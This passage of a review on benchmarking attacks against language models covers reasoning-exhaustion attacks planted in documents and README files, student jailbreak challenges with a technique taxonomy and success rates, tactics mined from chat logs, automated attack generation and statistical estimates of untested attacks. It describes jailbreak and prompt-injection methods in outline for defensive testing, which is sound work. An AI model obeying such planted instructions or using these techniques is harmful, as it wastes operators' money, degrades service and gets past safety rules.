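Kumar and colleagues measured the largest increase on OpenAI's o1, using 100 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens about 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440, and accuracy was 100% with and without the attack. On FreshQA, where o1 read much longer documents, the same attack raised the number of reasoning tokens only 13-fold.

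The attack was about equally strong in both cases. It added 7,280 reasoning tokens per question on SQuAD and 6,580 on FreshQA, but o1 used far fewer tokens on the SQuAD questions without the attack. A ratio alone can make an attack look much stronger just because the original task was easy, so test reports should also give the number of extra tokens.

The 46-fold increase that Iyer and colleagues call token amplification applies only to reasoning tokens. On SQuAD, the total including the input and the visible answer rose about 23-fold, from about 350 tokens to 7,970.

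Models other than o1 show the effect too. Across nine models, the amount of reasoning increased by a factor of 13 to 46 on SQuAD and 3 to 13 on FreshQA. Accuracy usually changed little, though Claude 3.7 dropped from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries.

Kumar and colleagues also conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, based partly on Claude Fable 5 generating 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. This comparison needs each model's token count without the attack, because a model that reasons longer about every question would also have a higher total.

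Their tests on coding agents show why a tester should count every kind of token. Instructions planted in a project's README file raised Claude Code's reasoning tokens by only 1.4 times, an increase the researchers call negligible. But the agent's other output rose from 2,495 tokens to 6,464, and the finished programs still passed all their unit tests.

### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose a company pays $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. These prices are invented, but the token counts below were measured on o1.

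| | SQuAD, plain | SQuAD, attacked | FreshQA, plain | FreshQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 160 | 490 | 7,270 | 7,600 |
| Reasoning tokens | 160 | 7,440 | 570 | 7,150 |
| Answer tokens | 30 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Cost per request | 0.18¢ | 6.08¢ | 1.97¢ | 7.30¢ |

The attack multiplies the cost of a request by 33 on SQuAD and by 3.7 on FreshQA, but the extra cost is similar, at 5.9 and 5.3 cents respectively.

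Suppose the company handles 10,000 requests a day and 5% of them use a poisoned document (also invented figures). If its requests resemble SQuAD, the daily bill rises from $18 to $48. If they resemble FreshQA, it rises from $197 to $223, or 14%. So a 46-fold increase in reasoning might be a serious expense for one company and hard to notice for another, depending on its ordinary costs and how many requests the attacker can reach.

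### The 100-fold delay

The evidence on latency comes from *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which searches for short prompts that produce extremely long responses. Its introduction reports a test on a private server with 16 Ascend processors. At five attack requests a minute, response latency rose by up to 100 times and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. The introduction doesn't name the model or give the normal latency, so it's unclear whether users waited seconds or many minutes.

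They describe a different test in much more detail. It used an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer-grade RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, with ten attack requests a minute and a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. Each request took around four minutes of computation. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average number of requests in progress, L, from the arrival rate λ and the time W that each request takes:

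$$L = \lambda W = 10 \text{ per minute} \times 4 \text{ minutes} = 40$$

If each request took six seconds instead, an average of one would be in progress. The attack therefore doesn't need heavy traffic. In practice, the situation is worse than the formula suggests, because requests that share a processor slow each other down and W keeps growing. After about 80 attack requests, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

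But this server was very small. Li and colleagues found that it still slowed down when they limited responses to 256 tokens. At ten requests a minute, that is only about 43 tokens per second. Ten ordinary requests a minute might have slowed it too. Testing ordinary requests at the same rate would show how much of the damage was due to the attack.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether the attack slows commercial services. On commercial models, they measured only response length, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, and they ran their stress tests only on private servers to avoid disrupting anyone. Their results are good evidence that a small private deployment can fail under a few requests a minute, but they don't show what would happen to a large provider with many more processors. Iyer and colleagues list the models behind the 100-fold figure as "Black-box LLM services", which could give the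 impression that the attack slowed commercial services.

The prompts also transferred poorly. Most of the prompts found for one model drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models. A fair test therefore needs a new search for each model, as with GCG's suffixes. The example searches in the paper cost between about 2 and 44 cents.

### The specification in Appendix E

In an appendix, Iyer and colleagues show how their table of targets and techniques could help someone design a missing test. They choose the cell for service disruption by instructional means, which has 13 leaves and 37 distinct attacks from 25 papers. They divide the leaves into three groups: computational exhaustion (six leaves), functional degradation (three), and resource consumption and safeguard exploitation (four).

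Several of these leaves do not involve length. One covers attacks that make a safety filter block legitimate requests, and another, attacks that make a robot freeze. A benchmark that only counted tokens would miss both, so testing resource exhaustion would fill only part of the service disruption row.

The appendix cites four papers as evidence, covering three of the 13 leaves. Three of the papers are *OverThink*, *ThinkTrap* and *BenchOverflow*. The fourth describes CatAttack, which adds irrelevant text to a question. According to Iyer and colleagues, CatAttack tripled error rates and pushed 42% of queries over 1.5 times their token budget. It had a smaller effect in a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, where it less than doubled the amount of reasoning o1 did.

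The two strongest results, from *OverThink* and *ThinkTrap*, seem to be in the wrong cell. *OverThink* puts its text in outside documents, which the audit defines as indirect injection. *ThinkTrap* finds its prompts by automated search, and the audit classifies GCG's suffixes, which come from a similar search, as obfuscation. Both attacks still belong in the service disruption row, so this doesn't weaken the case for testing that family. But a benchmark designer who started from this cell would be relying on evidence about attacks that belong in neighbouring cells.

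The appendix then proposes five measurements:

- the ratio of tokens generated with and without the attack
- the ratio of response times
- the cost in API fees
- whether the answer is correct
- throughput while the attack is under way

This list is sensible, and measuring correctness is particularly useful because it shows whether an attack only wastes money or also makes the answer wrong. A tester can measure the first four with ordinary access to a model. Throughput is harder to measure because the tester needs their own server and a realistic load of ordinary requests.

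Iyer and colleagues call the result a concrete benchmark specification, but it leaves out much of what a tester would need.

| Part of the test | What the paper provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Four papers on three leaves | Results for the other ten leaves |
| Threat model | A remark that the test should state the defender's capacity | Who supplies the text, who pays, and what hardware is under attack |
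| Attacker budget | The suggestion of a limit such as queries per minute | An actual limit, including the cost of any search |
| Measurements | Five metrics | Baselines and the number of repeats |
| Test cases | The names of 13 leaves | Tasks, prompts and matching harmless versions |
| Pass criterion | None | The amount of extra cost or delay that counts as a failure |

The missing budget matters because almost any service will slow down if an attacker sends enough requests. A result such as "throughput fell by half" means little unless the tester also states the attack rate and the size of the server.

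### Benchmarks that already existed

Iyer and colleagues claim that no public benchmark covers service disruption, which goes beyond the six benchmarks they examined. The claim was wrong when they wrote it, and their own evidence table cites a counterexample, BenchOverflow.

Feiglin and colleagues built their benchmark from ordinary-looking requests that invite very long answers. They did not search automatically for strange text or try to get around safety rules. The requests use nine strategies, such as asking for a huge number of items or for a long text in full. They sent 100 prompts per strategy to nine models, four times each, and stopped every response at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they sent 100 everyday prompts from a public collection of conversations. They reported the share of responses that reached 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens.

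All nine models wrote longer responses to the benchmark's prompts than to the everyday ones. Responses reached the limit most often when prompts used one of two strategies, demanding a specific, extreme length or asking for content that takes up an unusually large number of tokens. Most models' responses to the same prompt were similar in length, but those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 8B and two Llama models sometimes varied by more than 1,000 tokens. Testing each prompt only once could therefore miss a much longer response.

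The 5,000-token limit keeps the test affordable but restricts what it can detect. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens on the everyday prompts, so its average could rise by at most 16 times. GPT-5 averaged 1,933, perhaps because the count includes hidden reasoning, so its average could rise by at most 2.6 times. The test could not show anything close to a 46-fold increase for either model, however vulnerable it was.

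BenchOverflow is a dedicated test suite, so counting it would raise the audit's total from six of 24 cells to seven (29%), and the service disruption row would no longer be empty. But the audit links the benchmark to only one of the cell's 13 leaves. The benchmark measures tokens but not response time, cost or throughput. It also doesn't test agents or models that retrieve documents, so it would miss the attack in *OverThink*.

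Another benchmark published before the audit, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), compares automated attackers by how long they can keep a model from ending its response. It complements BenchOverflow, which contains no automated search.

More recent work examines agents. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against three resource-exhaustion attacks on τ²-bench, a set of tasks in which agents use tools. It measures task success and token use together, which is closer to what Iyer and colleagues asked for, although its purpose is to evaluate one defence. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), on denial-of-wallet attacks against agents, cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Agents can do this without an attacker, so the incidents are evidence that the harm occurs, but not of how often it is deliberate.

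### When a long answer is a fault

Feiglin and colleagues define overflow by the absolute number of tokens. By that measure, a model that writes 1,200 quiz questions because a teacher asked for 1,200 overflows as much as one that rambles for the same length. The teacher's request may be expensive, but the model did what it was told, and nobody is harmed if the teacher pays by the token.

*OverThink* gives much clearer evidence of a fault because the researchers asked the same question with and without the planted text. The model could answer correctly with 160 reasoning tokens, so the 7,280 it added when the planted text was present were unnecessary. Neither the user nor the company paying for those tokens had asked for the extra work.

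Shortening every answer is a poor defence. Feiglin and colleagues added a conciseness reminder to the everyday prompts and had a model judge the answers.

| Model | Average tokens, before and after | Full answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

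The number of full answers did not fall for GPT-5, but it fell sharply for the other three models. A benchmark that scored only brevity would rate Gemini's result very highly.

Hard limits have the same drawback. On the small server that Li and colleagues tested, a limit of 1,024 tokens barely helped. A limit of 128 kept the service stable but would make it useless for many tasks. Making long requests take turns with other users' requests worked better on a larger server, at least against a single attacker, but it also slowed legitimate work that needs long responses, such as mathematics.

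A fairer pass criterion would compare the resources each response uses with what similar tasks normally need. *Bounded Autonomy* estimates normal budgets from harmless runs, separately for each model and type of task. A benchmark could use such budgets to set a rule with two conditions, illustrated here with invented thresholds. First, no more than 2% of attacked requests may use more resources than the 99th percentile of successful harmless runs. Second, the success rate may fall by no more than two percentage points, including on tasks that need long answers. The first condition would catch the attack in *OverThink*, and the second would fail a defence that cuts every response short.

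An attacker could still get around this rule by disguising a request as a task that normally needs a long response. The benchmark should therefore also limit the total resources one account can use in an hour, and test whether an attacker who stays within that limit can still slow the service for everyone else.

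## Finding new attack families and adding them to a corpus

Iyer and colleagues found the gap in coverage of service disruption by comparing benchmarks with published papers. This method can only reveal attacks that somebody has already written up. Other researchers have looked for attacks by asking people to break a model or by searching real conversations. Some researchers now use software to turn new papers into tests.

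### Forty-eight students and an Italian model

In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2026), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Each student had a two-hour session. Of the nine tasks, three were to obtain biased statements or private data, three to obtain harmful or false information, and three to make the model break or reveal the instructions in its system prompt.

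The students wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, with about three attacking prompts in each. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%). About half of the successes came from the system-prompt tasks, which test prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

The researchers labelled every conversation by hand, using a taxonomy of seven families that they drew from the literature and refined during the challenge. A conversation could have several labels. They give no figure for how well the labellers agreed.

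| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an innocent-looking scenario | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other goals against the safety rules, such as never refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in long, distracting or fragmented tasks | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
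| Persuasion | Uses emotion, authority, urgency or threats | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false or increasingly harmful material | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or says the model is already unlocked | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
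| Automatic attacks | Reuses strings that earlier searches found | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |

"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here it affects only the conversation.

The ranking of the families is weak evidence. Even if the conversations were independent, the 95% margins of error would put the success rate between 13% and 23% for data poisoning and between 5% and 15% for encoding. The conversations probably weren't independent, because many came from the same students. The tasks also differed in difficulty. One system-prompt task had a success rate of 48%, so any family that students used often on that task would look stronger.

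How automatic attacks are classified can also change a family's success rate. The encoding family already covers short trigger strings, including ones found by software, but the researchers put conversations that relied mainly on such strings in a separate category. Moving all 51 conversations into the encoding family would raise its success rate from 9.4% to 13.2%, which is about the middle of the table.

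Giarrusso and colleagues say that jailbreaks often rely on combining techniques, but it isn't clear that combining them helped the students. Conversations that used any technique drew on nearly two families on average, and the successful ones drew on about the same number. Gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%). The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 (30%), slightly below the 31.1% success rate of one of the two techniques across all combined attacks.

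### Giving a detector the taxonomy

The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 recognise attacks. For each of 91 successful conversations, excluding the system-prompt tasks, they asked GPT-5 whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed two it had previously caught. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the conversations were independent.

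But the test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may only have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, harmless or not. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day and ten of them are attacks. Raising the detection rate by 12 percentage points would catch about one more attack a day. If the false alarm rate rose by one percentage point, the detector would also wrongly flag about 100 more conversations a day.

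GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Its average recall of the correct families rose from 0.22 to 0.26 with the taxonomy, so it still missed about three-quarters of them. Recall at the two more specific levels rose from 0.14 to 0.20 and from 0.17 to 0.23. A tester couldn't rely on this setup to sort new attacks, although Claude's labels for PIAtlas agreed well with a human's.

### Mining user conversations

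*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for tactics in two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been told to attack a model. It took single-turn conversations that a moderation filter had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model. This filtering probably removed some real attacks, such as encoded requests that the small model couldn't read.

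WildTeaming first defined 35 attack tactics from a manual reading of about 200 prompts. It then used GPT-4 to go through all the prompts, label each tactic as one of the 35 or as potentially new, and define the new ones. Grouping similar definitions with software reduced 105,438 mentions of tactics to 5,688 clusters.

A tactic could therefore count as new even if it was well known in the literature. Many of the clusters, such as starting with a content warning or blaming the model for not complying, are also far too narrow to be attack families. PIAtlas, by comparison, has only 34 techniques.

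The two logs yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, and only about 740 seem to occur in both. Another log would probably add many new clusters, either because users invent many rare tactics or because the software splits one tactic into several clusters.

The researchers then had a model combine randomly chosen tactics into new attacks. On GPT-4, this method did about as well as the rewriting attack PAIR at finding one successful attack per request (79.9% against 78.6%). It did better at finding several different attacks, with an average success rate of 60.1% for finding one to five distinct attacks in 30 attempts, compared with 44.9% for PAIR. Attacks counted as distinct if their texts were not too similar, so five distinct attacks could all belong to one family.

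The larger change was in training. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on general data, some with added safety examples that included their new attacks and some without. The table shows percentages.

| Safety examples added | Success of older role-play jailbreaks | Success of the new attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
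| Plain requests only | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmful requests only, plain and attacked | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| All types, including harmless lookalikes | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The fall from 71.0% to 1.7% exaggerates the benefit, because the same process generated the training attacks and the test attacks. The fall from 66.0% to 14.0% on older jailbreaks is better evidence, though some users in the logs may have been copying those jailbreaks. The third row shows why a corpus needs harmless prompts in the same style as each new attack. Without them, a model can score almost perfectly by refusing every prompt in that style.

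Anyone repeating this work on newer logs would have to deal with automated and copied messages, because a tactic that appears thousands of times may be the work of one person with a script. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, found huge spikes in the later part of a larger WildChat release and mostly used conversations from before September 2024. It also removed 677,000 conversations that came from 3,099 hashed IP addresses, most likely shared networks.

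### Turning papers into tests

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads recent papers and adds their attacks to its library. An AI agent searches for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each on novelty, difference from attacks already in the library, and reported success rate. The agent then writes code for the promising attacks and invents new ones by combining ideas from several papers. If an attack succeeds on less than 30% of a small test set, the agent revises its code before adding the attack to the library.

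The library grew from four attacks to twelve. The additions included few-shot examples, requests in the past tense, and attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. On 240 requests from HarmBench, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 75% with the four original attacks and 82% with all twelve. (One passage in the paper gives 86%, but its tables give 82%.) The margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so the gain could be close to zero. The gain is also weak evidence of better coverage, because the eight new attacks might all belong to families that the library already had.

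The 30% threshold favours attacks that work quickly. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt would fall below it, even though an attacker who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A resource-exhaustion attack would probably fall below it too.

A more recent system, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reproduces published results more systematically. It uses one AI agent to plan the code for an attack, a second to write it, and a third to check it line by line against the plan. It reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, eight of them from the text of the original papers alone. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

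Errors in both directions offset each other in that average. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. The system also makes an extra attempt to repair an attack that falls more than ten points short, but not one that overshoots, which pushes the average up. An attack can overshoot because the new code fixes a fault in the original or because it has changed the attack.

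Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on the jailbreak tests AdvBench or JailbreakBench. Their method can keep a jailbreak benchmark up to date, but it won't reveal that another kind of attack is missing.

*MobileJailBench* (2026) creates new tasks around the weaknesses that testing reveals in a model, and validates them before adding them. It has 520 tasks for agents that operate phone apps, and an attack succeeds if the phone ends up in a forbidden state. The success criteria stay fixed within each evaluation. Creating tasks from known weaknesses should test those weaknesses in more depth, but it is less likely to reveal an unfamiliar attack family.

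Developers also see attacks on their own services. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes starting with conservative safeguards and improving them based on what it learns from real-world use. But a developer can improve a safeguard after an attack without adding that attack to the next model's safety test. A system card would be more useful to outside testers if it listed the attack families added to the test since the previous model, how the developer found them, and how that model performs on them.

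### Other languages and longer conversations

All these routes share the limits of their sources. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, earlier jailbreak datasets with Italian prompts contained only single-turn attacks and classified them by harm instead of technique. One dataset was a manual translation of English prompts.

Translating English attacks can't produce ones that depend on another language's writing system. Promptfoo's database lists CSSBench, a test for Chinese in which attackers replace characters with romanised spellings or with words that sound the same. These tricks would fit under obfuscation in PIAtlas, so they don't require a new family, but speakers of each language still need to contribute attacks and check that the model has understood them.

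Longer conversations are harder to add. *WildTeaming at Scale* used only single-turn conversations, and the students in Rome averaged about three prompts. An August 2026 review of multi-turn jailbreaks, also called *SoK* but unrelated to the PIAtlas paper, found that most methods use one continuous conversation and few spread an attack across separate sessions or several branches of a conversation. A defence against those attacks has to link evidence between sessions or branches, so a defence's success at monitoring a single conversation doesn't show that it would stop them.

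For a multi-turn attack, the corpus has to include the rule or the attacking model that chooses each message, and a limit on the number of turns. A transcript isn't enough, because the attacker's second message responds to the target's first answer, and another model will answer differently.

### From a report to a corpus entry

When a researcher reports a new attack, the tester should first reproduce it under the original conditions and then run it under the benchmark's own, as Fang and colleagues do. If the attack fails under the original conditions, the report or the code used to reproduce it may be wrong. If it fails only under the benchmark's conditions, the difference may come from the target model, the requests or the judge. If the original model is no longer available, the tester should record in the corpus entry that nobody has reproduced the published result.

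Reports of new attacks may come from practitioners or community submissions as well as research. Maple and colleagues use all three sources for the MLCommons benchmark and don't invent any attacks themselves.

Next the tester has to check whether the new attack duplicates one already in the corpus. Names are a poor guide, since GCG alone appeared under 29 different names. Software can find the existing attacks with the most similar text or description, but a person should decide whether the new one works differently. A near-duplicate can still be worth keeping as a variant of an existing attack, as long as it doesn't count as extra coverage.

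Two people should then independently place the attack in the taxonomy. If it doesn't fit, the tester should search for more examples before adding a category, as both MLCommons and PIAtlas require. In the meantime, the attack can go into a visible "unclassified" group, since forcing it into the nearest category would hide that the taxonomy might need to change. If the taxonomy does change, the tester should relabel the older attacks but keep their old labels on record.

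The entry also needs several variants, the rule for producing them, and some harmless prompts in the same style. The tester should choose the strongest variants using practice requests that aren't in the benchmark, since choosing them on the benchmark itself would inflate the success rate.

Before publishing a score, the tester should have people label a set of responses to the new attack that includes many real violations. Even if the judge catches all 60 violations in a set, its miss rate for this attack could still be as high as about 5%. If the judge misses many, the tester should leave the attack out of the published score until the judge improves.

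Adding the attack changes the meaning of the overall score. Suppose version 1 of a benchmark has ten attacks with an average success rate of 20% against some model. Version 2 adds two attacks that succeed 50% of the time. The new average is

$$\frac{10 \times 20\% + 2 \times 50\%}{12} = 25\%$$

Adding two new attacks to a benchmark of ten can make a model appear less safe, although only the test has changed. The benchmark's maintainers should therefore report a separate score for the original ten attacks and run some older models on the new version. Separate scores can also reveal overfitting. If the ten old attacks succeed 8% of the time against a later model but the two new ones still succeed 50% of the time, its developer may have trained it on the old set.

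If the judge changes, the tester can run the new judge on stored responses, which takes less compute than running every old model again. To do this, the tester must store the responses and record the versions of the attack code, the target model and the judge.

### Estimating how much is still missing

However carefully testers add attacks, they can't list the ones they have never seen. They can sometimes estimate how often such attacks will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

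$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of observations. If a tester collects 500 attempts and 15 techniques appear only once, the chance that the next attempt uses an unseen technique is about 15/500, or 3%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 500 attempts at random and check whether its technique appears among the other 499. It will be missing only if the removed attempt was one of the 15 singletons, which happens 3% of the time. The next real attempt has almost the same chance of using a new technique, since it follows 500 attempts instead of 499.

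The result doesn't mean that 3% of techniques are missing, because unseen techniques tend to be rare. Estimating their number requires a different formula, such as the Chao1 estimate:

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where S is the number of types seen so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the 500 attempts contain 60 techniques, ten of them seen twice. Then the estimated total is about 71. The collection would represent 97% of attempts but only 84% of techniques.

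Böhme (2018) brought these estimates to software testing in *STADS*. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software to try to crash it. Böhme treated each path that an input takes through the software as a species, and each input as an animal caught by an ecologist.

In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash. It found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. An input that caused the first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a crash was no higher than that. After 24 hours, the chance of a new path had fallen to eight in ten million. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* describes the resulting rule, which is to stop testing once the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a chosen threshold.

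The estimated number of paths was less reliable. At 12 hours, the formula gave a total of about 6,370, which suggested that the fuzzer had found 78% of them. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, which meant the fuzzer had found about 91% by the 12-hour point.

Researchers have also applied Good–Turing reasoning to machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a deployed system will encounter situations for which it has too few examples or none. A similar measure for attacks could count every technique with fewer than, say, five examples as insufficiently tested.

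Five hundred attempts are not many for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for N independent observations. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 500 attempts and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 23 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 26%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution. But guaranteeing an error of at most three points would take about 28,500 attempts.

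### Why adaptive attackers break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next attempt has the same chance of using each technique as earlier attempts did. This assumption fails for adaptive attackers, who change approach after seeing how the defence responds, and these are the attackers for whom the tester most needs the estimate.

Suppose 40% of the 500 attempts used role-play, and the developer then blocks role-play completely. Those attackers have to try something else, and a quarter of their next attempts use an unseen technique. If everyone else carries on as before, the chance of an unseen technique becomes

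$$0.6 \times 3\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 11.8\%$$

which is almost four times the estimate. An attacker who knows what is in the test set can do worse damage by choosing only techniques that are missing from it.

Many fuzzers also adapt, building new inputs from earlier discoveries. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well on one such fuzzer, although they apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later introduced corrected estimates, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. These corrections don't solve the problem for jailbreaks, because a tester can study a fuzzer's program for choosing inputs but doesn't know how a human attacker will react to a new defence.

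Combining tactics at random, as *WildTeaming at Scale* does, is easier to analyse because the probabilities can stay fixed. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticises that method for not learning from earlier successes. Learning would probably make the attacks stronger, but it would also make the Good–Turing estimate less reliable.

Copying can make the estimate far too low. If everyone who submitted one of the 15 singletons submitted the same attack again, there would be 515 attempts and no singletons, and the estimated chance of an unseen technique would fall to zero. Counting each technique once per person would avoid this particular error.

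The estimate also depends on how attacks are categorised. In the Rome challenge, the smallest of the seven families appeared in 100 conversations, so the estimated chance of meeting a new family is zero. The list may be complete, or the labellers may have fitted every unfamiliar attack into an existing family. Testers who use the estimate should count techniques rather than broad families, include unclassified attacks, and start a new count whenever the defence changes.

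## How the taxonomies agree and differ

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how testers categorise attacks, and so does any coverage figure. Classifying the same three attacks under each scheme shows how much this matters:

- an optimised string, which is a harmful request followed by a meaningless suffix that GCG found
- an encoded role-play, in which the model plays a character and the harmful part of the request is in code
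- a repeated request, which is the plain request sent 1,000 times with the same settings

Two reviews of the jailbreak literature are useful additions because they label attacks in opposite ways. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 papers and gave each attack every label that applied. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, published in May 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues sorted 34 attacks into seven types and gave each attack only the type that matched its dominant mechanism. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review paper. The PIAtlas paper is another.)

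| Scheme | Optimised string | Encoded role-play | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, perturbation and prompt families | Perturbation | Prompt families and perturbation | Sampling |
| Dong and colleagues | Optimised template | Handmade template | No class for repeats |
| Iyer and colleagues | Obfuscation | Persuasion or obfuscation | No column |
| Maple and colleagues | Transfer text perturbations | Role-play or encoding | No category |
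| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation | Scenario framing and obfuscation | Plain command |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Automatic attacks | Impersonation and encoding | "No technique" |
| Hong and colleagues | Prefix/suffix manipulation and gradient-based optimisation | Obfuscation and encoding, intent concealment, behaviour vulnerabilities | No category |
| Xu and colleagues | Logprob-based | Strategy-based or flaw-based | No type |

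Iyer, Damianakis, Xu and their colleagues classify GCG themselves. Most of the other entries are based on a scheme's written definitions, and another reader might place a few of them differently. PIAtlas covers these attacks only when they override an application's or user's instructions. It also labels all three as instruction manipulation, as it does nearly every injection.

### The string and the search that found it

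The taxonomies place the optimised string differently, mainly because some classify the text and others classify the search that produced it. PIAtlas has a technique for meaningless strings, regardless of how the attacker found them. Xu and colleagues define their logprob-based type by the signals the attacker reads from the model, such as token probabilities or gradients. Hong and colleagues have one label for the suffix and another for the gradient search. In the MLCommons taxonomy, the string could go under adversarial triggers or under prompt optimisation and search, a leaf in a different family.

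These choices affect how readers interpret a coverage table. If a tester copies a published suffix into a chat window, the test counts as a logprob-based attack under Xu's scheme and as a white-box attack, meaning one that uses the model's internals, under Hong's. A reader of the table might then think the model had faced an attacker who saw its gradients, although the tester never did.

Grouping attacks by search method also puts very different texts in the same category. Xu's logprob-based type includes both GCG and AutoDAN, which produces readable prose. A filter that rejects gibberish would stop most GCG suffixes but let AutoDAN's prompts through, so a single success rate for this type would be hard to interpret.

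Xu's other types follow several criteria. An attack is LLM-based if another model writes the prompts, multi-round if it takes several turns, and flaw-based if it exploits a weakness of a particular model. A role-play that a second model rewrites over several turns fits at least three of the seven types. The dominant-mechanism rule allows only one type per attack, but two labellers could easily choose different ones.

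### One label or several

Single-label and multi-label taxonomies differ most on prompts that combine role-play with encoding. Xu and colleagues classify DAN, a famous role-play prompt, as a strategy-based attack and CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, as a flaw-based one. A prompt that uses both techniques has to go under one type or the other, and the MLCommons taxonomy has the same limitation.

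Single labels make totals simple, as in the MLCommons taxonomy, and make two reports that follow the same rule easy to compare line by line. They also put more examples in each category, which matters because the number of possible label combinations grows quickly. The 4,663 curated templates in PIAtlas have 41 different combinations of classes, or 631 when techniques are included, with an average of about seven templates for each of the 631. Measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points can take about 100 attempts, so measuring all 631 would take about 63,000, compared with 600 for the six classes.

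The case for multiple labels is that they preserve the combinations that a one-leaf rule hides, which is why Hong and colleagues use them.

But multiple labels can make coverage look better than it is. The encoded role-play alone falls under three of PIAtlas's six classes. If the model refuses it because it recognises the role-play, the tester learns nothing about encodings, yet obfuscation still appears as covered in the table. A tester can avoid this by sending four versions of the request: plain, role-play only, encoding only, and both together. This is practical for one pair of techniques, but testing every combination of six classes would take 64 versions of each request.

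A taxonomy can apply several labels to the same part of a prompt, so the number of labels doesn't always match the number of tricks. Hong's scheme labels the role-play both as intent concealment, for the story in the text, and as a behaviour vulnerability, for the model's tendency to play along.

It isn't clear which approach gives more repeatable labels, because Iyer's team and PIAtlas checked their labels in ways too different to compare.

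A benchmark can store every label that applies to an attack and use a fixed rule to reduce them to one when counting. If it stores only one label, the others can't be recovered. PIAtlas already has an order in which annotators check for the classes, starting with obfuscation and ending with instruction manipulation, so a benchmark could count each attack under the first class that applies. The encoded role-play would then always count as obfuscation. This rule is arbitrary but repeatable, and it doesn't require anyone to guess which part of the prompt made the attack succeed.

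### Why the repeated request disappears

Of the eight schemes in the table, only the division into sampling, perturbation and prompt families has a place for the repeated request. The reason is clearest in Xu's definition of a jailbreak, where the attacker turns a harmful prompt into a new one:

$$P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$$

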